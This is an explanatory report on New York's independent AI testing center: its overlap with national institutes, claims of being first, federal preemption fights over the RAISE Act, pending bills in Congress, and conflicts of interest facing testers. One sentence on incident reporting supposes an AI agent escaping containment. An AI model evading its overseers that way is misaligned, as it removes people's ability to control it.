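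The shortage of specialists is harder to address. If the center hires a tester from CAISI or a nonprofit, the country has no more testing capacity than before. The plan to use scientists who already work at New York universities reduces this problem, because most of them would not otherwise be testing frontier models.

Cooperating with the national institutes would address several of these objections. AISI already pays for outside research, including through its Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with £15 million. CAISI's mandate provides for voluntary agreements with private evaluators as well as developers, according to SSTI. It is unclear whether a public university would count as a private evaluator, but CAISI could presumably work with the center in some other way. If the center agreed with both institutes on who would test what, it could concentrate on subjects they neglect. An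 agreement with CAISI might limit what the center could publish, and the center should refuse it if it would lose the right to publish its own findings.

The case for the center is good if it does work that the national bodies don't do or don't publish, but weak if New York wants a smaller copy of AISI. The center's list of research fields suggests it will do work that the national bodies don't. Hochul's promise to test the most powerful systems could lead it to duplicate AISI's work instead, because a ranking of famous models attracts more news coverage than a new method for containing agents.

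### Was New York first?

State officials and reporters have described the center as a first in different ways. In January, SUNY called it the "first-ever independent AI research center at any public university" in the country and set the goal of making it the "only public academic center" for foundational technical research into the safety, security and transparency of AI. SUNY's November launch release, *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026), described a "first-of-its-kind statewide effort". CBS News called it the first center of its kind in the country, and News 12 called it "first-in-the-nation".

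The January claims are wrong. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, a public university. Its researchers do foundational technical work on AI safety. In 2023, two federal agencies gave $20 million to an institute for trustworthy AI led by the University of Maryland, also a public university. Cornell, where Morrisett works, is a member of that institute.

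SUNY itself had announced an earlier AI center, the INSPIRE Center, in May 2024, which was to expand AI research for the public good (SUNY, 2024). The undefined word "independent" might be meant to distinguish the Binghamton center from all of these. But the Binghamton center also receives government money, so it isn't independent either if such funding disqualifies a center.

The November claim is stronger, though its wording matters. Slashdot's headline, which follows Politico's story, refers to the "Nation's First State AI Testing Program". Shanklin kept to the safer statement that New York will test AI models independently. Other states already have programs that involve AI testing of some kind, or plan to:

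| State | Program | How it differs from New York's center |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | A "learning laboratory", under a 2024 law | Companies try out AI products with temporary relief from some rules, while the state studies the results |
| Texas | A regulatory sandbox, under a law in effect since January 2026 | Companies test their own products for up to 36 months with some protection from enforcement |
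| California | CalCompute, a public computing cluster planned under SB 53 | It would supply computing for research, as Empire AI does |
| California | Independent audits of AI models' safety | The governor has ordered officials to speed up the system; outside auditors would presumably do the checking |

Texas has a state AI testing program in the ordinary sense, since a company can test a medical chatbot under the state's sandbox. But neither Texas nor Utah has set up a center where scientists independently test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities. Individual research groups at state universities have run such tests for years, as Kang's team did in Illinois, but without the support of a statewide testing program.

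The best-supported claim is therefore that New York appears to be the first state to launch a dedicated center for independently testing frontier AI systems. California's audit system could still produce the first findings about a frontier model under a state program if it starts work before New York's scientists finish their first test.

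## Could the federal government stop New York's program?

Congress or a court could stop much of the RAISE Act, but the center would be far harder to stop. The Act imposes duties on private companies, and Congress can override a state law of that kind, which lawyers call preemption. The center doesn't depend on such a law. Its scientists can buy access to an AI product or download an open-weight model, and the state and the center's donors pay for the work. A federal ban on publishing what they find would conflict with the First Amendment, except perhaps for classified information.

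As of December 6, 2026, no federal statute overrides the Act, and there is no known federal lawsuit against it.

| Possible federal action | Effect on the RAISE Act | Effect on the center |
|---|---|---|
| Congress overrides state laws on frontier AI | Some or all duties end | Testing continues, but DIGIT has little or nothing to enforce |
| A court strikes down the duty to publish safety frameworks | Other duties may survive | Scientists rely on frameworks published under California's law, if that survives |
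| Agencies withhold grants from New York | The Act stays valid, but the state is under pressure not to enforce it | Scientists could lose money for unrelated research |
| Congress creates a federal testing regulator and leaves state laws alone | The Act stays in force | Routine testing matters less, and the center may seek a federal role |

If the Act fell, the center would lose its link to enforcement and be closer to the research center that Hochul announced in January.

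### Trump's order on state AI laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and gives federal officials several ways to press the states:

- The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the policy.
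- The Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- Commerce also had to make states on the list ineligible for part of their federal broadband money, as far as the law allows. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
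- Two White House advisers had to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state AI laws.

The order cannot cancel the RAISE Act by itself. Under the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override state law, but a president's instructions to federal officials do not. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts set aside their own procedural rules. Trump's request for a draft law is consistent with this limit, since a statute passed by Congress could override the act.

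The draft law also had to leave some subjects to the states, including child safety, AI computing infrastructure, and state governments' own use of AI. Empire AI's computers appear to fall under the exception for infrastructure, so even the administration's preferred law probably wouldn't affect them.

The Commerce Department missed its deadline and had still not released its list when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* discussed the department's review after April 24. The delay held up other parts of the order, because the FCC's 90 days begin only when Commerce publishes the list.

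### What the Justice Department has done since

The federal government has already tried to have a state AI law struck down under the order, in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, to block the law, which targets "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unfair treatment by automated systems in areas such as hiring. The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the first such federal challenge since Trump signed the order.

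In its statement on the case, the Justice Department argued that Colorado was violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The law required companies to prevent even unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different races or sexes, but allowed some discrimination meant to promote diversity. That argument hardly applies to New York, because the RAISE Act sets no rules on discrimination.

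It is unclear whether the task force ran the case. Colorado's law was the only state law Trump criticized by name in the order, but the department did not respond when Axios asked whether the suit was part of the same effort (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). Jenner & Block noted that the department's statement did not mention the task force.

Colorado yielded to the pressure without a final ruling. It agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had decided whether to suspend it, Jenner & Block reported. A compromise bill then dropped the mandatory bias audits and disclosures and moved the start date to January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). By July the state had repealed its original regulations, but Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that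 those rules were still at the center of a new federal proposal. This matters for New York because a lawsuit can make legislators retreat long before a judge rules.

In August the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people. It filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view without becoming a party to the case (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). In November the department formed another task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, 2026). How it relates to the 2025 task force is unclear.

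There is no known federal suit against California's frontier AI law either, almost a year after it took effect. That is mildly reassuring for New York because the two laws are so similar. But xAI sued Colorado less than three months before that state's law was due to take effect. New York's Act takes effect on January 1, and a company or the Justice Department could still ask a court to suspend it before or after then.

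### The arguments New York would face

A challenger could claim that the RAISE Act conflicts with federal law. A conflict exists if Congress has expressly overridden state rules, regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for them, or passed a law that a state rule obstructs. None of these fits the Act well today, because Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI safety. The main federal testing programs have been voluntary, and a company can take part in them and still send its reports to DIGIT. If a classified federal test revealed a dangerous ability, the Act would let the company redact it from its public documents on national security grounds.

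An FCC reporting standard could create a conflict, but only if the agency had the power to issue it. In a similar case in 2024, the federal appeals court that covers New York upheld a state law requiring internet providers to offer cheap plans to poor households. The court held that the FCC could not stop New York from regulating broadband prices because the agency lacked the authority to regulate them itself. Congress has never clearly given the FCC power over AI developers' safety reports.

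The second likely argument concerns interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have long read this as a limit on state laws that favor local businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily. A frontier developer usually releases the same model nationwide, so it cannot easily follow one set of safety practices for New York and another for Ohio. Trump complained in the order that some state laws "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders".

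New York has a good reply to the argument that its law interferes with interstate commerce. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raise most of the pork sold there. The Court held that a law's effects outside the state were not enough to make it unconstitutional. The RAISE Act applies to New York companies as well as Californian ones, and its exemption for Empire AI hardly favors a local competitor, since Empire AI doesn't sell AI models. New York's case would be weaker if it tried to regulate a model that a company built and used entirely in California. The Justice Department has not pushed the commerce argument so far. According to Jenner & Block, its Colorado complaint does not discuss effects on other states.

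Compelled speech is probably the argument most dangerous to New York. The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak. Courts usually allow a state to require plain facts, such as a warning on a product, but they are more suspicious when it requires opinions on a disputed subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court in California found that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. An AI company could argue that "catastrophic risk" is just as disputed, and that New York is forcing it to discuss dangers it doesn't believe in.

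The state could answer that companies choose their own danger thresholds and write their own frameworks, so nobody has to repeat the government's opinion. Recent rulings offer the state some support. In October 2025 a federal judge in Manhattan dismissed a challenge to a New York law that makes stores disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. xAI challenged a California AI transparency law in *xAI v. Bonta*, and AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Joins xAI Colorado AI Law Challenge 2026* (2026) lists that law as "upheld". But neither ruling settles the question, because a safety framework contains many predictions and judgments, unlike a price notice, which is a single sentence of fact.

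Some of the Act's duties are more open to legal challenge than others. A report to DIGIT that an agent escaped on a certain date is factual and confidential, much like the accident reports that other industries file. A public assessment of how likely a model is to help a terrorist is closer to an opinion. A court could strike down the duty to publish assessments and keep the duty to report accidents. The center would then have fewer public documents to check, but DIGIT would still learn about accidents.

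### The dispute between Albany and Washington

Hochul said in September that Trump's approach was an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions", Spangler reported. Trump has called worst-case scenarios about AI a "hoax" and warned that too much regulation would help China. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation" and that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy.

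The official's objection is reasonable in principle. Fifty laws with different definitions and deadlines would take up time that safety staff could spend on safety, and one large state can in practice set the rules for a product sold everywhere. States were regulating AI more six months after Trump's order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

The patchwork of state laws is still small for frontier models, though. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with frontier-model laws, California, New York and Illinois, and all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, also describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks, despite the federal government's opposition to state laws. A company subject to all three laws has to duplicate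 some paperwork but faces few conflicting requirements.

Hochul's charge has also become harder to sustain. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The RAISE Act has no such requirement, so on this point the White House now asks for more than New York does. That makes it awkward for the administration to argue that New York's milder reporting duties are too burdensome.

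### The bills before Congress

For much of 2026, federal AI proposals included preemption of state laws. A bipartisan House draft in June would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft offered only a voluntary federal testing program. That month the White House and Congress also discussed limiting state AI laws in exchange for support on child safety legislation, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). A Senate draft in September went further on safety by letting the federal government block unsafe models, but it too would have overridden state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

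Opponents of preemption appealed to Congress that month. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Common Cause, among other groups, asked the Senate for a national minimum that states could exceed. Twenty-six state attorneys general from both parties also urged Congress to regulate AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

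By early December there were three major federal proposals, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift". All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
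| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organizations | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The most striking change is in the FRONTIER Act. When Trahan joined two Republicans on the original bill in July, it was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

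Under a national minimum, a state can add to the federal rules. Suppose Congress required incident reports within 15 days. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, and a company would satisfy both rules by reporting within 72 hours. If the federal rules were a maximum instead, New York could no longer enforce its shorter deadline. A court might still have to decide whether a particular New York rule is "stronger" than its federal counterpart or merely different.

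None of the three is law or likely to become law soon. Sponsors must reintroduce any bill that the current Congress doesn't finish before it ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump can veto what they pass. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19 in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most of the act's measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028.

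A federal regulator would change the center's role. Under the FRONTIER or MONITOR Act, the center could apply to become an independent verification organization. That might give it access to unreleased models, but it would probably have to accept federal rules on methods, secrecy and deadlines.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would see models before the center did, so the center's tests of public products would add less. The center would be more useful for critiquing the federal tests, developing new methods, and training evaluators, who would be in high demand. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned, in comments on a federal testing plan, that a testing requirement binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If the federal government passed a strong law but didn't provide the staff to carry it out, New York's scientists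 might be among the few outsiders able to notice.

### Pressure through research grants

The administration could use federal money to hurt the center without changing any law. In his order, Trump told agencies to consider giving certain grants only to states that have no conflicting AI law or that sign a binding promise not to enforce one while the grant lasts. Officials could try to apply this to SUNY as part of the state government. Binghamton might then lose money for cancer research because of a decision by DIGIT or the attorney general that the university can't control.

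New York could challenge such a condition in court. Congress controls federal spending, so an agency generally needs authority from Congress to attach conditions to a grant. The Supreme Court also requires conditions on states to be clear and related to the purpose of the funding, and a link between cancer research and AI incident reports would be hard to show. But a lawsuit can take years, and a laboratory that loses its grant may have to lay off staff within months.

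The co-directors' universities have already faced this risk. In March 2025 the administration canceled about $400 million in grants and contracts with Columbia, which agreed that July to pay more than $220 million to settle the dispute. Cornell reached a $60 million settlement in November 2025 after a similar freeze. Those disputes were mainly about antisemitism and civil rights, and no agency is known to have threatened a grant over the center or the RAISE Act. Still, a professor whose laboratory depends on federal money might decide not to join the center, or not to sign a report that would anger the White House, and outsiders would not know why.

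## Can New York restrain AI companies and profit from AI too?

The day after the launch, Hell Gate asked in its headline whether New York could rein in AI and also profit from it. The line beneath described an "uneasy honeytrap dynamic". A honeytrap is a lure that leaves its target open to pressure. Here the lure would be the jobs and tax revenue that AI brings, and the risk is that the state would go easy on AI companies.

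Hochul has been open about wanting both. "Whoever dominates the AI industry will dominate the next chapter of history," she said at a 2024 event for Empire AI, according to Caribbean Life's *Hochul seeks to make NY a global leader in artificial intelligence*. In January, Governor Hochul's office (2026) presented the center itself as a step toward doubling research at SUNY and making New York a national leader in AI innovation.

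### What New York gains from AI

There is no known official estimate of AI's share of New York's economy or tax revenue. Such an estimate would be hard to make because much AI work takes place inside banks, hospitals and media companies, which official statistics count under other industries.

The most visible gains are in New York City. Amazon, Google and OpenAI have opened new offices there, and founders have started more than 2,000 companies, according to *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), a report by the New York City Public Advocate, an elected watchdog. The report attributes much of the city's growth since the pandemic to the technology sector as a whole. Empire AI is still an expense for the state, which funded it in the hope that it would eventually lead to jobs and discoveries.

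An AI company's office can bring the state more revenue than a fine. Suppose a company employs 1,000 people in Manhattan at an average salary of $300,000, and they pay about 6% of that in state income tax. The state would collect $18 million a year, while the RAISE Act's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million. A governor who cared only about revenue would not fine the company if doing so risked losing the office.

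The state's largest exposure to AI is probably through Wall Street. The state comptroller estimates that the securities industry has paid roughly a fifth of New York's state taxes in recent years. Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, told reporters in May that Wall Street had done well "in no small part because we are financing the AI boom", according to Route Fifty's *AI is a ‘New York story’* (2026). A test result that frightened investors could therefore hurt the state's budget even if the company tested had no employees in New York.

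But AI could also cost New York a great deal. City Comptroller Mark Levine and his economists give it about a 50/50 chance of helping the city's economy. Their most likely scenario, at 35%, is higher productivity with limited disruption, according to BK Reader's *AI Report Warns NYC Economy Faces Major Uncertainty*. In others, markets fall or automation replaces workers faster than new jobs appear. To prepare, Levine wants the city to raise its rainy day fund to 16% of tax revenues, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Mark Levine Issues First-of-Its-Kind Report on AI’s Potential Impact* (2026).

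These fears give officials a reason to restrain AI companies as well as to court them. New York also has less to lose from a damaging test result than California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters.

### The pause on data centers

On July 14, 2026, Hochul made her boldest move against the industry so far, signing an executive order that pauses state environmental permits for new large data centers for up to a year. It was the country's first statewide moratorium of this kind, according to the Associated Press' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). State agencies will use the time to study the centers' effects on energy, water and air, and the pause will end once they have set standards.

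Hughes and Chayes (2026) explain in *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York* that the order covers data centers above 50 megawatts that did not yet have permits to begin construction. It exempts facilities tied to biomedical research, manufacturing and some other uses. Fifty megawatts would power roughly 25,000 chips like those in Empire AI's newest machine, and is at least ten times what Empire AI's new building will use at first.

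Business groups and construction unions objected immediately. The Long Island Association warned that investment would go elsewhere, and the head of a national plumbers' and pipefitters' union called the order a job-killer. Hochul was willing to anger employers and part of organized labor a few months before an election, though voters' worries about utility bills also helped her politically.

The cost to the state is harder to judge. The Associated Press noted that New York had not been a destination for the biggest data centers, so Hochul mostly delayed future income. But the 50-megawatt threshold covers most of the data center proposals pending with the state's grid operator, according to Hughes and Chayes.

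The moratorium is weak evidence of how Hochul would react to damaging test results for an AI model, because it deals with electricity, water and noise. A company can train a dangerous model in Texas and sell it in New York without building anything in the state.

Hochul also wants more money from the data centers that eventually get permits. Her July announcement, reposted by WebWire as *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, included guidance to help towns negotiate payments from developers and a plan to repeal sales tax exemptions for "massive" data centers. At the state's 4% rate, repeal would bring in $40 million for every $1 billion of newly taxable equipment. It would end a subsidy but also give the state a bigger financial stake in every project it approves.

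### How these interests could weaken testing

The center has published no results, so nobody can show that money has influenced them. Research on banking, medicine and other fields where testers face similar pressures is a better guide to the danger.

State regulators can be more lenient than federal ones with the same company. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered American banks on a fixed schedule, and Sumit Agarwal and colleagues used this rotation in a 2014 study to compare them. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often, partly because state regulators gave weight to the local economy. New York's DIGIT belongs to the department that regulates the state's banks. The study covered many states and doesn't show that New York's examiners are lenient, but critics of the state's dual role worry about the same incentive to protect the local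 economy.

The center might show leniency by not publishing a report. Drug research shows how much this can distort the evidence. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues checked 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration against what medical journals had published. The agency had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were not published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the agency had judged 51% positive.

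AI testing has had a similar problem. In 2025 Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking of AI models, had let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 versions before one release. If 27 equally good versions were each scored with a standard error of 10 points, luck alone would make the highest score about 20 points too high on average.

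Turner's team could find the missing trials only because the companies had registered them first. If the center preregisters its tests, it could publish the list with a deadline for each result, perhaps 90 days, and keep a model's name secret until the test was over. If an official then withheld a result, readers could see from the list that it was missing.

Tom Secunda, one of the center's donors, owes his fortune to Bloomberg, which sells data and software to investors and trained an AI model for finance in 2023. Training that model took well under 1% of the computing that would bring it under the RAISE Act, so the center is unlikely to test Bloomberg's work. But Bloomberg's customers invest heavily in AI companies, and the center's unnamed donors may have closer ties to those companies.

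The scientists' own grants are probably a more common problem. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) found that more than half of the AI professors whose funding they could identify at four leading universities had received money from large technology companies. SUNY has such ties too. Its Albany campus works with IBM on a Center for Emerging AI Systems, according to University at Albany's *Statement on Governor Hochul’s Empire AI Consortium*. IBM develops AI models and has its headquarters in New York State.

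Funding of this kind can influence findings without anyone faking data. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers on drug and medical device research. Studies with industry sponsors reached favorable results and conclusions about 1.3 times as often as others, and the usual measures of study quality did not explain the difference. Sponsors may choose easier comparisons, or researchers may give sponsors the benefit of the doubt. Either could happen in AI testing, where results depend heavily on which tasks testers pick and how hard they try to get around a refusal.

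Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but it doesn't work well alone. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain and colleagues, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more if the guesses were too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

Recusal is stronger, as long as the center applies it company by company. If the rate the Abdallas found held for the center's 80 scientists, more than 40 would have received money from big technology companies. Barring all of them from testing would cripple the center, but it could keep a scientist with a Google grant away from Google's models with little disruption.

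The best evidence for any remedy comes from pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common pool, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The RAISE Act's compulsory fees could serve as such a pool if DIGIT is allowed to spend them on the center.

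Spangler reported that DIGIT's deputy director, Marc Gilman, came from an AI security company. That background doesn't necessarily bias him toward AI developers, since a security company may gain from stricter rules. He also knows how companies comply with rules in practice, which few career officials do.

Hopes for a future job are harder to detect than past jobs. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient toward other firms that might have hired them. The center's young testers will be in much the same position with AI companies.

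New York bars former state employees from appearing before their old agency for two years after they leave. That rule covers DIGIT's staff, but it would not stop a Columbia researcher from testing a company's model in May and joining the company in June. The center could ask its testers to report job discussions with a company immediately and hand any work on that company to someone else. A long ban on taking industry jobs would be a mistake because it would drive away the people the center most needs.

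A developer that can end a tester's access to its models has influence even if it never makes a threat. Medical contracts show what companies ask for when they have this power. In a 2006 study, Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues examined the protocols of 44 company-initiated drug trials from the 1990s. Half of the protocols gave the company ownership of the data, a right to approve the article, or both. None of the published articles mentioned these terms.

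Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, made a similar bargain. OpenAI paid for Epoch's difficult mathematics test, FrontierMath, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch had agreed not to reveal OpenAI's role until about the time the company announced its o3 model in December 2024, along with a record score on the test. Epoch later said it should have insisted on more openness. The score may have been fair, but readers could not take the arrangement into account until it was disclosed.

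The center could avoid this by using one standard agreement for all developers and publishing it. The agreement might give a company two weeks to correct errors, but no veto. If a company refused those terms, the center could explain in its reports on the company's public products why it had no deeper access.

### Can a state police an industry it depends on?

New York has both restrained Wall Street and profited from it. In the early 2000s, Attorney General Eliot Spitzer investigated banks whose analysts publicly praised stocks they disparaged in private, partly to win business from the companies that issued them. In a 2003 settlement with Spitzer and other regulators, ten firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion, including $432.5 million for independent research. Finance was the state's most important source of tax revenue at the time, and it still is.

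The study of bank ratings still matters despite that history. A prosecutor can build a career on a famous case, but few people notice when an examiner decides not to lower a rating. The center will also make many decisions that few people notice, such as which model to test first or whether a weak result deserves another month of work, and these decisions need fixed rules more than a lawsuit does.

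A large AI industry also gives the state more leverage. The RAISE Act covers only models with a link to New York, so the state would have a much better claim over a model OpenAI used only internally if staff in Manhattan had worked on it. AI companies also want New York's banks, hospitals and government agencies as customers, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the state.

A state with thousands of AI engineers and several strong computer science departments can also find people who know how developers build and test models. Research and oversight can share equipment. A scientist may use Empire AI to study an open-weight model one week and check its safeguards the next, though neither project alone would justify buying the machines. But many of the best testers will have worked for AI companies or taken their money, so the state will have to manage conflicts of interest that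 it can't remove.

### Reactions to the center

Few people outside the state government and the center's partners have commented publicly on the center. Spangler's report on launch day included no outside reaction, and Newsroom America's account of Wing's appointment came from Columbia, her employer. As of December 6, 2026, no AI company, union or civil society group is known to have taken a public position on the center. They may be waiting for its first tests, and they have little to oppose because the center has no power over companies.

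Reactions to New York's other AI measures hint at where groups might later stand on the Binghamton center. The industry group Tech:NYC welcomed DIGIT, which suggests that it would accept a predictable testing program. The building trades attacked the data center order because it threatened construction jobs, which the Binghamton center doesn't. Environmental groups supported the order but wanted it to go further. Food & Water Watch complained that it left out smaller data centers that local residents had also opposed, according to Hughes and Chayes.

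City officials have called for stronger protection from AI. In *NYC Is Not Ready for the AI That's Already Here*, Levine (2026) wants Congress to set strict safeguards against catastrophic risks and an independent federal agency to enforce them. Like Hochul, the New York City Public Advocate wants both safety and growth, calling for guardrails and predicting that the city could rival Silicon Valley.

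Some state lawmakers want binding rules as well as research. In *New York still needs more AI regulation*, published four weeks before the launch, State Senator Gonzalez (2026) urged Hochul to sign bills on AI chatbots and data centers that the legislature had already passed. Hochul had issued her own data center order in July instead of waiting for the legislature's version, which Gonzalez sponsored. Her office said that bill was complex and needed more work, but did not rule out signing it.
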